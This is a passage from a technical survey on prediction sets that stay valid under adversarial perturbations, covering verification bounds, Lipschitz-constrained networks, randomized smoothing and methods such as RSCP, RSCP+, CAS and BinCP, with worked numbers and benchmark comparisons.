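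### Bounds from verifying the network

Both constructions need a bound on the score over infinitely many inputs. Neural-network verification methods can provide this bound by proving what a trained network can output when its input varies within a known region. The simplest methods pass ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if one neuron's value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

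That range is valid but can be much too wide. Suppose the second neuron always equals the first minus 0.3, because both respond to the same pixels. The true range is then 0.7 to 0.9, a third as wide. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. Better verifiers compute tighter ranges by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. Complete verifiers compute the exact range, but they need so much computation that they are practical only for small networks.

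Jeary and colleagues used this approach in VRCP, a method with a test-time version and a calibration-time version. Their verifiers were CROWN and α-CROWN, which is slower but gives tighter bounds. Both give valid bounds that may not be exact. They set a coverage target of 90% and attacked the test images with PGD, within a Euclidean distance of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two datasets. The table gives coverage under attack and average set size.

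| Dataset (number of labels) | Ordinary sets | VRCP, test time | VRCP, calibration time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 87.8%, 1.72 | 98.6%, 4.45 | 99.5%, 5.02 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 89.0%, 6.70 | 97.1%, 22.53 | 98.3%, 23.68 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 88.6%, 38.20 | 95.8%, 72.49 | 96.5%, 77.76 |

The attacks reduced the coverage of ordinary sets by only one to two percentage points. To make up for that loss, VRCP returned sets 1.9 to 3.5 times as large and exceeded the coverage target by six to ten points. Part of this excess comes from loose bounds, and part may come from perturbations inside the ball that are worse than those PGD found. The experiment cannot separate the two, a common problem when a guarantee against all attacks is tested with only one.

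The balls are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.03 lets an adversary change up to 58 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 each. The distances of 0.125 and 0.5 mentioned earlier are about 4 and 17 times as large.

Verification has the advantage of working with other ways of measuring distance. Jeary and colleagues also limited the change to each pixel value to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, the test-time version then gave sets averaging 2.26 labels with 94.7% coverage, compared with 1.74 labels and 87.2% for ordinary sets. But the common limit of 8/255 is about 31 times larger than the one they used.

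Computing the bounds took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for the larger CIFAR-100 network. For CIFAR-100, the calibration-time version needs about nine hours of computation, done once, to process 4,500 calibration images, while the test-time version adds roughly seven seconds to every answer. The test-time version produced slightly smaller sets in all three rows of the table, a small benefit given the delay.

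Larger networks are harder to handle. Jeary and colleagues expect that complete verifiers will become infeasible on them and that faster ones will give bounds too loose to be useful. Massena and colleagues tried to include VRCP in an ImageNet comparison but could not run it at that scale. However, Jeary and colleagues did not train their networks to resist attacks, and they note that adversarial training would tighten the bounds.

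### Bounds built into the network

A developer can build a network whose sensitivity has a known limit, instead of analysing a finished one. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L · d. Most networks without attention layers satisfy this for some L, but finding the smallest such L is computationally intractable. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. For example, if each of 20 layers can at most double a change, this method gives an L of about a million.

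Massena and colleagues use networks whose layers have constrained weights, so that L is 1 for the network as a whole. They turn the network's raw output f for label y into a score,

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x, y) − b) / T),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and b and T are constants. The sigmoid never has a slope above 1/4, so an adversary who moves the input by at most r can move the score by at most

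r / (4T).

With r = 0.02 and T = 0.05, the limit is 0.1, as in the ten-class example. A larger T would lower the limit but would also bring the scores of different labels closer together, so the sets would not necessarily shrink. Their size depends on how far apart the network's raw outputs are compared with r. Wide margins between labels give small sets, but the constraint on L makes wide margins harder to learn.

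Because the limit is the same for every input and label, subtracting 0.1 from every test score has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the threshold, so the two constructions give the same prediction sets. Robust prediction then requires almost no computation beyond running the network.

This allowed Massena and colleagues to scale to ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. At r = 0.02 and a target of 90%, their sets averaged 111 labels with 97.4% coverage, and each image took 0.012 seconds. The strongest competing method, which derives its score bounds from random noise added to the input, took 7.9 seconds per image and returned all 1,000 labels every time. That method was tested on 500 images, while the main test of the new method used 50,000, but the new method averaged a similar 118.5 labels when run on 500 images.

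A set of 111 labels excludes most of ImageNet but is far too long for someone who wants an answer, and a rule that accepts only single-label sets would reject it. The comparison also changes both the network and the source of the bounds, so it does not isolate the contribution of the Lipschitz limit. It covers only one small radius. Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work, and their guarantee applies only to Euclidean distance. Anyone who wants to protect an existing network without Lipschitz constraints would have to replace it.

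A defender who finds the enlarged sets too large can keep the ordinary ones and calculate how far their coverage could fall. Gendler and colleagues proposed a way to do this, which gave a minimum coverage of 86% in the earlier example, where the threshold was 0.8 and attacks could raise a score by at most 0.1. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in that guarantee. The threshold is computed from the calibration scores, so those scores are not independent evidence of how often a true label's score falls well below it. The 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues repeats the error.

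The defender can fix this by counting scores in a separate set of labelled examples and allowing for sampling error. If 860 of 1,000 new examples have a true-label score of at most 0.7, the defender can claim about 84% coverage under attack with 95% confidence. Massena and colleagues also prove a version that holds for all radii at once, so the defender doesn't have to choose an attack strength in advance. Using that version lowers the figure in this example to about 81%.

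### Balls for text and network traffic

The containment argument does not depend on distance. A ball can be defined by any rule for what the adversary may turn each input into, such as "delete one word" or "switch on at most three features". For data made of zeros and ones, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) set separate limits on how many ones the adversary may add and how many it may delete. This suits sparse data such as the links in a network, where adding a link is very different from removing one.

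Such rules often work in only one direction. Suppose the adversary can delete a word from a message but not insert one. The original then lies one insertion away from the received message, and a defender who checks only deletions may never consider it. The second premise still holds, but the third fails because the defender's number no longer bounds the score at the true original. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore define an inverted ball containing every input the adversary could have started from. The test-time construction has to use the inverted ball, while the calibration-time construction starts from clean examples and so uses the ordinary ball.

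The type of edit an adversary makes can determine which construction is practical. A 100-word message has at most 100 versions with one word deleted, so a defender can score them all during calibration and needs no verifier. Working backward from a received message of 99 words, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would mean considering five million possible originals. If the adversary inserts a word instead, working backward is easier because there are few possible originals but millions of possible altered versions.

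In some systems, the defender can choose inputs that the adversary cannot affect. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) applies this idea to programs that sort network connections into normal traffic and types of attack. An intruder controls how many packets and bytes they send, but Li treats some other features, such as the number of packets that come back, as beyond the intruder's control. If the score uses only those features, altering the connection does not change its score, so the prediction set stays the same and does not need to be enlarged. Coverage remains the same as on unaltered connections, even if the intruder knows the threshold, the calibration data and the true label.

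Features that depend on the ones the intruder controls directly must also be removed. A packet rate, for example, is a packet count divided by a duration. To look for these dependent features, Li randomly alters the controlled features eight times for each connection in a sample and discards every other feature that changes.

Li tested the method at a 95% coverage target, using three language models of seven to eight billion parameters fine-tuned on traffic from connected devices. The attack tried 20 alterations of each connection and kept the one that gave the true label its worst score.

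- With all features, the models labelled more than 99% of clean connections correctly, but coverage under attack was below 1%.
- With five unreachable features, coverage was the same with and without the attack. Accuracy was between 86% and 92%, a loss of 7 to 14 percentage points.
- With only the directly controlled features removed, which Li tried on one of the models, accuracy was 94% and the attack lowered coverage by at most one point.

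Coverage is unchanged in the second case by construction, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The experiment does not show whether an intruder on a real network would be unable to change the five features. These include the duration of the connection and the number of packets the other side sends back. An intruder who sends slowly can prolong a connection, and one who makes more requests will usually get more replies. Li alters rows in a table of features, not live traffic, and acknowledges that some altered rows may not correspond to any real sequence of packets. The theorem is sound, but its guarantee does not cover an intruder who can affect even one of the five features.

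The third option looks attractive for a defender who can tolerate a small loss of coverage. It kept more accuracy than the full restriction and withstood the one attack that Li tried, but it has no guarantee against a stronger attack.

### Changes that alter the true label

All of these results count a prediction set as correct if it contains the label of the *clean* input, which makes sense only if the perturbation does not change the true label. Perturbing an image by a distance of 0.03 will not turn a cat into a dog, but inserting the word "not" can make a favourable review unfavourable. A robust set for the altered review must contain "favourable" with the stated probability, and may omit "unfavourable", which is now the correct label.

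A larger perturbation ball protects against more changes, but some of those changes produce inputs with a different true label, and for those inputs the guarantee protects the wrong answer. Choosing the ball therefore requires knowledge of the subject. For text, a limit on the number of edited words is rarely sufficient, because one word can affect the label more than ten others. A list of permitted synonyms comes closer to preserving the label, but it excludes many realistic attacks.

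### An adversary who chooses clean inputs

Robust coverage assumes that the clean input is drawn at random. An adversary who can choose the clean input needs no perturbation, because they can pick one whose prediction set already misses the true label. A zero perturbation is within any permitted radius, but the guarantee's first premise fails because a deliberately selected example is not exchangeable with the calibration data.

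In intrusion detection this takes no special effort, since intruders choose the type of attack. Li also calibrated on randomly altered traffic, and overall coverage came close to the 95% target. But for rare types of attack it was as low as 48% on one dataset and 60% on another, and more calibration data did not help. The detector is therefore much weaker against an intruder who specialises in such an attack than it is overall.

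Separate thresholds for each label raised the lowest of these figures to 98% and 94%, but made the sets noticeably larger on the first dataset. The separate thresholds protect against an adversary who chooses the type of attack, but not against one who searches within a type for connections that the detector misclassifies.

Enlarging the prediction sets slows such a search but does not prevent it. A system that covers 98.6% of clean photographs still fails on about one in 70. An adversary with a copy of the classifier and a supply of labelled photographs can therefore expect to find a failure after about 70 tries, and can then submit that photograph repeatedly. Learning guarantees exist for test inputs that an adversary selects, but they rely on abstention instead of perturbation balls.

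## How added noise bounds the effect of a perturbation

Randomized smoothing works for large networks, where verification is too slow, and it doesn't need the special network design that a built-in Lipschitz limit requires. The defender runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The share of copies that receive a given label changes slowly as the input moves, and the limit on this change depends only on the noise.

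Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but their guarantee was looser than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance, which later work has largely adopted.

### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier that returns a single label, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

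g(x) = the label c with the highest probability Pr[ f(x + ε) = c ].

Here ε is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each colour value. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", then g returns "cat" with p = 0.9. This p is how often f returns "cat" under random noise, and it can differ greatly from the probability that the network outputs for "cat".

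The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 194. The certified perturbations have a length of around 1.

### The worst function with the same average

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. If an adversary moves x by a distance r, the cloud moves with it. The defender knows that f labels a share p of the original cloud as "cat" and wants to find how small that share could be in the shifted cloud.

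Analysing f directly would bring back the difficulties of verification, so the defender considers every function that labels a share p of the original cloud "cat" and finds the smallest share of the shifted cloud that any of them labels "cat". Since f is one of these functions, it must label at least that share of the shifted cloud "cat".

Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) describe the solution as a packing problem. The worst function must assign "cat" to a share p of the original cloud. The probability of "cat" in the shifted cloud is lowest when the points labeled "cat" are common in the original cloud but rare in the shifted one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the shifted density to the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst function therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, and it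 labels everything behind the boundary "cat" and everything beyond it something else.

Only one dimension now matters. Measured along the shift in units of σ, positions in the original cloud follow a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal number is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. The boundary lies at Φ⁻¹(p), because a share p of the cloud has to lie behind it. The shift moves the cloud towards the boundary by r/σ, so the share still behind it is

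Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. A perturbation of length 0.25 moves the cloud by 0.5 standard deviations, which leaves Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or 78%, of it behind the boundary. So at least 78% of the noisy copies of the altered photograph are still labelled "cat", for any network and any direction of attack. For a perturbation of length 0.5, the lower bound is 61%. The same argument in reverse gives an upper bound on the share another label can reach, with a plus sign in place of the minus.

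For every base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) is Lipschitz and can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The same bound applies to the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, so smoothing can also bound conformal scores.

### The certified radius

"Cat" remains the most common label as long as its share stays above one half. The lower bound equals one half when r/σ = Φ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is

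R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. No perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the label that g returns.

This formula assumes the worst about the other 10% of copies, namely that they all have the same label. If the defender knows that the runner-up has a share of at most q, the radius becomes

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If "dog" is the runner-up with 5%, the radius rises to 0.73. The second formula can also certify a label that gets less than half the copies. For example, the radius is 0.18 when the top label gets 45% and the runner-up gets 20%. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, presents the radius using this second formula. Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula because they found that most of the remaining copies usually go to a single runner-up.

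Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that the shares alone can guarantee. For any perturbation longer than the radius, some base classifier has the same shares at x but gives a smoothed classifier whose label changes under that perturbation. A particular network may be much more robust than this worst case, so a small certified radius is weak evidence that an attack exists. For example, they construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, even though its certified radius at one input can be made as close to zero as desired.

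### Estimating the share from samples

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two stages. They first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label comes up. Using the same copies for both stages would bias the count upwards, because the winner of a vote tends to have been lucky. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true share with a probability of at most 0.001, and they use this bound in the formula for the radius. (This 0.001 concerns only the random noise and has nothing to do with the α of conformal prediction.)

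The table gives the radius for σ = 0.5 at 99.9% confidence. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 1,000 copies it is 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. This is the largest radius any photograph can get from 1,000 copies at this σ and confidence, even if the base classifier returns "cat" for every possible input.

| Noisy copies | 90% labelled "cat" | All labelled "cat" |
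|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.64 | No limit |

More copies make little difference to the photograph with a 90% share, since 1,000 already give most of its radius. They matter for photographs on which the base classifier almost never errs, but even a hundred times as many copies raise the maximum radius only from 1.23 to 1.91. This ceiling appears in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, who at σ = 0.5 certified correct labels for 29% of photographs at a radius of 1.5 and for none at 2.0.

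### Two reasons to abstain

A smoothed classifier can abstain when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the counts of the top two labels and abstains unless the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. With a probability of at least 99.9%, it either abstains or returns the label that the smoothed classifier g gives to the input received. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so if an adversary has altered the input, g may give the original a different label.

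The classifier can also abstain when the certified radius is too small. The defender chooses a required radius r, computes the certified radius R for the input received, and accepts only if R is at least r. If the adversary moved the input by less than r, the clean original lies inside the certified ball, so g gives it the same label. Apart from the 0.1% sampling risk, such an adversary can cause abstention but cannot change an accepted label. The certification procedure also abstains when its lower bound on the top share is one half or less, because the simpler formula then gives no positive radius.

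The two tests can give different results. If the classifier labels 600 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat" and 400 "dog", the first test accepts because "cat" is clearly the more common label. But even if the true share of "cat" were exactly 0.6, the radius would be only 0.13 at σ = 0.5, so a defender who requires a radius of 0.5 would abstain.

Both guarantees hold only if the defender draws fresh noise after the adversary chooses the input. They apply to each submission separately, so an adversary who can resubmit the same input gets another chance of a sampling error each time.

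An adversary can force abstention fairly easily. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can push the top two labels to nearly equal shares without leaving the certified ball, which makes the prediction procedure abstain at a high rate. The second test is more vulnerable, because moving an input by a distance d can reduce its radius by as much as d. A photograph with a radius of 0.64 passes a required radius of 0.5, but after a perturbation of length 0.5 its radius may be only 0.14. To rule out forced abstention, the clean photograph needs a radius of 1.0, twice the requirement. At σ = 0.5, this requires a "cat" share of 97.7%, compared with 84.1% to pass the test without a perturbation.

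On ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, the vote was too close to call for 12% of inputs with 100 noisy copies and for 1% with 10,000. The extra copies therefore produced answers for another 11% of inputs, but the answers for 7% of inputs were wrong. The smoothed classifier is often wrong when the vote is close, so using fewer copies loses fewer correct answers than the increase in abstentions suggests.

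### Stable but wrong

A certificate means that no perturbation within the certified radius will change the label, but the label may still be wrong. If the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a wolf image "dog", the smoothed classifier returns "dog" with a large certified radius.

Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that are correctly labelled and certified at the required radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) also report the share of inputs that are certified, whether or not the label is correct. On ImageNet with a required radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70.06% of photographs, and certified accuracy was 56.08%. If the certificate decides which photographs to accept, the accepted-error rate is the difference, about 14%, and the selective risk is 14/70, or 20%, even without an attack.

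An adversary can raise the accepted-error rate, but not above the error rate of g on clean inputs, apart from sampling errors. Since g gives an accepted input the same label as its clean original, an accepted error can occur only where g already mislabels the original. This limit is high for the 2019 ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, which mislabelled 43% of clean photographs.

### Accuracy lost to noise

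The noise causes part of that error rate. Ordinary training photographs don't contain such heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images, but the noise still hides some detail. Their ImageNet classifiers labelled 67% of clean photographs correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Certifying large radii still requires a larger σ, because the radius is proportional to it.

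*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions and makes accuracy uneven across classes. A single certified accuracy for the whole dataset hides these differences, just as marginal coverage can hide a group for which the prediction sets miss the true label too often.

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from removing the noise before classification. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues placed a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together serve as the base classifier.

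However, the denoiser makes mistakes, and its output can differ from the photographs the classifier learned from. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for the noise whose denoised result most misleads the classifier, and train the classifier on those cases. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius in the 2019 work. The middle column shows the results Hedayatnia and colleagues report for the 2022 method with a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images.

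| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The gain since 2019 is large at every radius, though part of it comes from bigger and better pretrained networks. The 2025 method's lead over the 2022 one is less certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so a figure of 64% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Denoising has no clear advantage at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, their method certified 69.6%, while a 2019 method that trains the classifier on attacks against its smoothed version reached 74.9%.

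In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) change the denoising by treating it as a long series of noisy steps that adapt to the input, and they extend the certificate to the whole series. They report that this can improve both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

### Many runs for one answer

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. At that sample size, certifying 50,000 photographs takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). A prediction without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. A defender who accepts only certified answers has to compute a certificate for every input, because any of them may have been altered.

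Denoising at first increased the computation required. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that one diffusion-based method took 52 minutes to process a single photograph using 10,000 noisy copies. They train one network to produce similar internal representations for an image at different noise levels, so that a single run per copy replaces separate denoising and classification. On ImageNet, this reduced computation by a factor of 85 on average compared with diffusion-based methods, and certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average than with the 2022 method. The new method still needs thousands of copies per photograph. Some substitutes for the certificate need less computation, but their guarantees are weaker.

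Lipschitz networks need only one run and no random sampling, but they have been less accurate than smoothing. In the ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, a 2023 network certified without noise reached 35.0% certified accuracy, against 56.08% for smoothing, although the two used different architectures. The gap may be narrowing. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation needed to keep the weights within the required constraint during training, and scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters, from at most 32 million in most earlier systems. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

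### Small changes to every pixel

Gaussian smoothing works well against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, but is much weaker when the limit applies to each colour value separately. Changing each of d values by b moves the image a Euclidean distance of b√d, so if every value can change, a certified radius of R guarantees protection only up to a change of R/√d per value.

For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388. A radius of 1 allows the adversary to change one colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. If the adversary can change all 150,528 values, the same radius covers a change of only about 0.66/255 per value, which is less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Covering changes of up to 8/255 in every value, a common limit, would require a radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have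 to be at least 3.2 to reach that radius, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

A better calculation from the same shares cannot fix this, because the tightness result shows that the perturbations that can be ruled out using the shares form exactly a Euclidean ball. An adversary who changes every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation far outside that ball. A stronger guarantee requires more knowledge of the network or a different kind of noise.

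Higher resolution does not necessarily reduce the protection per colour value. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling the height and width of an image allows twice the noise with the same accuracy, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. The certified radius and √d then both double, so the protection per colour value stays the same. Better base classifiers help more, but the protection they improve on is small. At a radius of 3, where Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 29% of ImageNet photographs, the guarantee covers a change of about 2/255 to every colour value.

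## Prediction sets built on randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can provide the score bounds that robust prediction sets need, even for networks too large to verify. The bounds apply to the score averaged over random noise. The defender can only estimate this average, and most work since 2022 has tried to reduce the computation this takes.

### Smoothing the score

Gendler and colleagues call their method randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It takes an ordinary score s between 0 and 1, such as one minus the label's probability, and replaces it with

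s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + ε, y) over the noise ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise of scale σ. A perturbation of length r changes this new score by at most r/σ, for any network, label and direction. The defender calibrates on the new score as usual and then raises the threshold from τ to τ + r/σ. The enlarged set contains the ordinary set for the unseen clean input, so it keeps that set's coverage.

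Suppose calibration sets the threshold at an average score of 0.8 and σ is twice the radius r, so r/σ = 0.5. On the Φ⁻¹ scale the threshold is 0.84. Raising it by 0.5 gives 1.34, which corresponds to an average score of 0.91. A label now enters the set if its average probability over the noisy copies is at least 0.09, rather than 0.2.

A larger σ reduces r/σ, but the added noise also obscures more of the image. On CIFAR-100, Gendler and colleagues got the smallest prediction sets when σ was about twice the radius r.

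Smoothing recovered most of the lost coverage even before the threshold was raised. With ordinary scores, attacks reduced coverage to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet. With smoothed scores and an unchanged threshold, coverage was 87%, 87% and 88%, and raising the threshold brought it slightly above the 90% target. Smoothing does not explain the whole gain over ordinary scores, because the smoothed scores came from a network trained on noisy images, the ordinary scores came from one trained on clean images, and the attacks also differed.

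### The sampling error missing from the proof

The limit of r/σ applies to the exact average. RSCP estimates that average from 256 noisy copies, or 64 on ImageNet, and its proof treats the estimate as exact. Gendler and colleagues left bounding the estimation error to future work. Yan and colleagues argue that without such a bound the guarantee is invalid in practice, even though the method performs well in tests.

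Fixing this by putting a confidence bound on each calibration score requires all the bounds to hold at once, because the threshold depends on every score. Yan and colleagues consider 10,000 calibration examples with a 99.9% bound on each score. The probability that all the bounds hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

Their method, RSCP+, avoids this by using the measured average itself as the score. This score is random, but the defender draws fresh noise for every example, so the n + 1 scores are still exchangeable and ordinary calibration works. It remains to connect the average measured at the altered input with the one the defender would have measured at the clean input. The argument goes through the exact averages:

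1. The average measured at the altered input is close to the exact average there.
2. The exact averages at the altered and clean inputs differ by at most r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale.
3. The exact average at the clean input is close to what the defender would have measured there.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the two sampling errors. For N noisy copies, it says that the measured average exceeds the exact one by at most

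b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

except with probability β, and the same holds for an error in the other direction. RSCP+ therefore includes a label if

measured average − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + r/σ).

It also calibrates τ for a coverage of 1 − α + 2β, which makes up for the two chances of failure.

Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and β = 0.001, so b is √(6.91/512), or about 0.116. This is a large correction for a score that runs from 0 to 1, and it applies on both sides. With τ = 0.8 and r/σ = 0.5, adding b to τ gives 0.916, which is 1.38 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Adding r/σ gives 1.88, which converts back to an average score of 0.970 on the right-hand side. With the other b added, a label enters if its measured average is at most 1.086, and every label enters because no score exceeds 1.

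The same happens at any threshold above about 0.64. At τ = 0.8, even 1,024 copies would exclude no labels, and with 4,096 copies a label with an average probability of 0.044 would still enter the set.

The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.125, the correction enlarged the sets from an average of 2.11 labels to all ten. RSCP+ without further changes also returned every label on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

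### Moving scores away from the threshold

Yan and colleagues offer two remedies, both meant to make a raised threshold admit fewer labels. Raising the threshold by r/σ increases coverage on clean inputs by roughly r/σ times the density of true-label scores at the threshold. If few scores lie there, the defender loses little by raising it.

The first remedy, post-training transformation, leaves the network alone and changes the score before smoothing. It ranks each score among the true-label scores of 500 extra labelled examples and divides the rank by 500, which spreads true-label scores evenly between 0 and 1. It then applies

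sigmoid((rank − 0.9) / T), with T = 1/400.

This turns a rank of 0.89 into 0.018 and a rank of 0.91 into 0.982, and nearly all scores end up close to 0 or 1. Before smoothing, the density at the threshold falls from 1 to 4T, or 0.01. (The paper's appendix gives 1/(4T), which would favor a large T, but the small value that Yan and colleagues chose fits the correct formula.) The transformation never reverses the order of two scores, so it would leave ordinary prediction sets unchanged, and it matters here only because the defender averages the scores afterwards.

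The other remedy, robust conformal training, changes the network. Like the training method of Bao and colleagues, it sets a threshold on one part of each batch and penalizes large prediction sets on the other. It also smooths the scores using a few noisy copies of each input and raises the threshold by r/σ. It replaces the threshold and set membership with smooth approximations so that training can adjust the weights.

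On CIFAR-10, the transformation reduced the average set from 10 labels to 2.29. On CIFAR-100, the average set had 26.1 labels with the transformation alone and 18.3 with the training added. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.25, the best result was 59.1 labels. Yan and colleagues report improvements by factors of up to 4.36, 5.46 and 16.9, respectively.

These ratios make the method look better than it is, because the baseline in each case returns every label, the worst possible result. The ratio can also be larger when a dataset has more labels. The absolute set sizes are more informative, and by that measure the CIFAR-10 result is useful, while 59 labels is still a long list. The extra labelled data does not explain the gains, because the baseline still returned every label when it was given the same 500 examples for calibration. The training contributed less than the transformation. Training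 made no difference on CIFAR-10 with the simple score and slightly enlarged the sets with the cumulative one.

The ImageNet figure also depends on a better sampling bound. With the simple score and the transformation alone, the prediction sets still contained all 1,000 labels. Yan and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality at the altered input with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance of the measured scores. For a label that scores 1 on all 256 copies, this reduces the correction from 0.116 to 0.070.

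Most of the 1,000 labels are implausible on every noisy copy, so this small change can exclude hundreds of them. That probably explains the fall from 1,000 labels to 59. The new bound is looser than the old one for labels whose scores vary a lot between copies, and the defender cannot use it for the clean input because nobody measures the variance there.

Using more copies also makes the sets smaller. On CIFAR-10 with the transformation, going from 256 to 4,096 copies reduced the average set from 2.29 labels to 1.82, but each photograph took sixteen times as many runs. Without any sampling correction the average was 1.78, so at 4,096 copies the correction added only 0.04 labels.

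### Bounding the whole distribution of scores

RSCP and RSCP+ summarise the scores of the noisy copies by their mean, but very different distributions can have the same mean. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) use the whole distribution of scores in a method called CDF-aware sets (CAS), named after the cumulative distribution function.

Suppose a label scores 0.2 on half the noisy copies of a received photograph and 0.8 on the other half, so that the mean is 0.5. With r/σ = 0.5, a defender who knows only the mean has to allow for a mean as low as Φ(0 − 0.5), or 0.31, at the clean original. The distribution rules this out. Every copy scores at least 0.2, and that remains true at the original, because noise around one input can reach the same points as noise around the other. Only the share of copies that score 0.8 can change, and it can fall from 50% to 31%. The lowest possible mean is therefore

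0.2 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.39.

CAS makes this calculation for many score levels, applying the Gaussian bound to the share of copies above each level, and adds up the results. Raising the lower bound on the score keeps more wrong labels out of the set.

The gain disappears for scores that take only the values 0 and 1, because the mean then determines the whole distribution. Yan and colleagues' transformation pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so it already captures part of the benefit of CAS. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared CAS with RSCP, which does not transform the scores, so their results do not show how much CAS would add to a transformed score.

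CAS gave smaller prediction sets than RSCP at every radius on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Cora-ML, a network of linked scientific papers. The gap grew with the radius, until RSCP's sets were two or three times as large. When both methods corrected for sampling error, RSCP returned nearly all ten CIFAR-10 labels at the larger radii, while the CAS sets stayed small.

CAS corrects for sampling error with a bound on every calibration example, which Yan and colleagues considered too demanding. The correction is smaller than one might expect from the figure of 0.00005, because a defender can divide one small failure probability among all the examples, and Hoeffding's correction grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Dividing 0.001 among 10,000 examples raises the correction at 256 copies from 0.116 to 0.177, and with 10,000 copies it is only 0.028. Zargarbashi and colleagues use a tighter inequality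 designed for whole distributions.

However, they used 10,000 copies per input, and the correction could still make the sets much larger. In their experiments where an adversary could change every calibration photograph by up to 0.25, it enlarged the average CIFAR-10 set from 4.48 labels to 7.32.

### Counting passes and failures

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's BinCP (binarized conformal prediction) uses fewer copies by recording only whether a label passes or fails on each one. A label passes on a noisy copy if its score there is at most a cutoff t. The prediction set includes the label if it passes on at least a share p of the copies.

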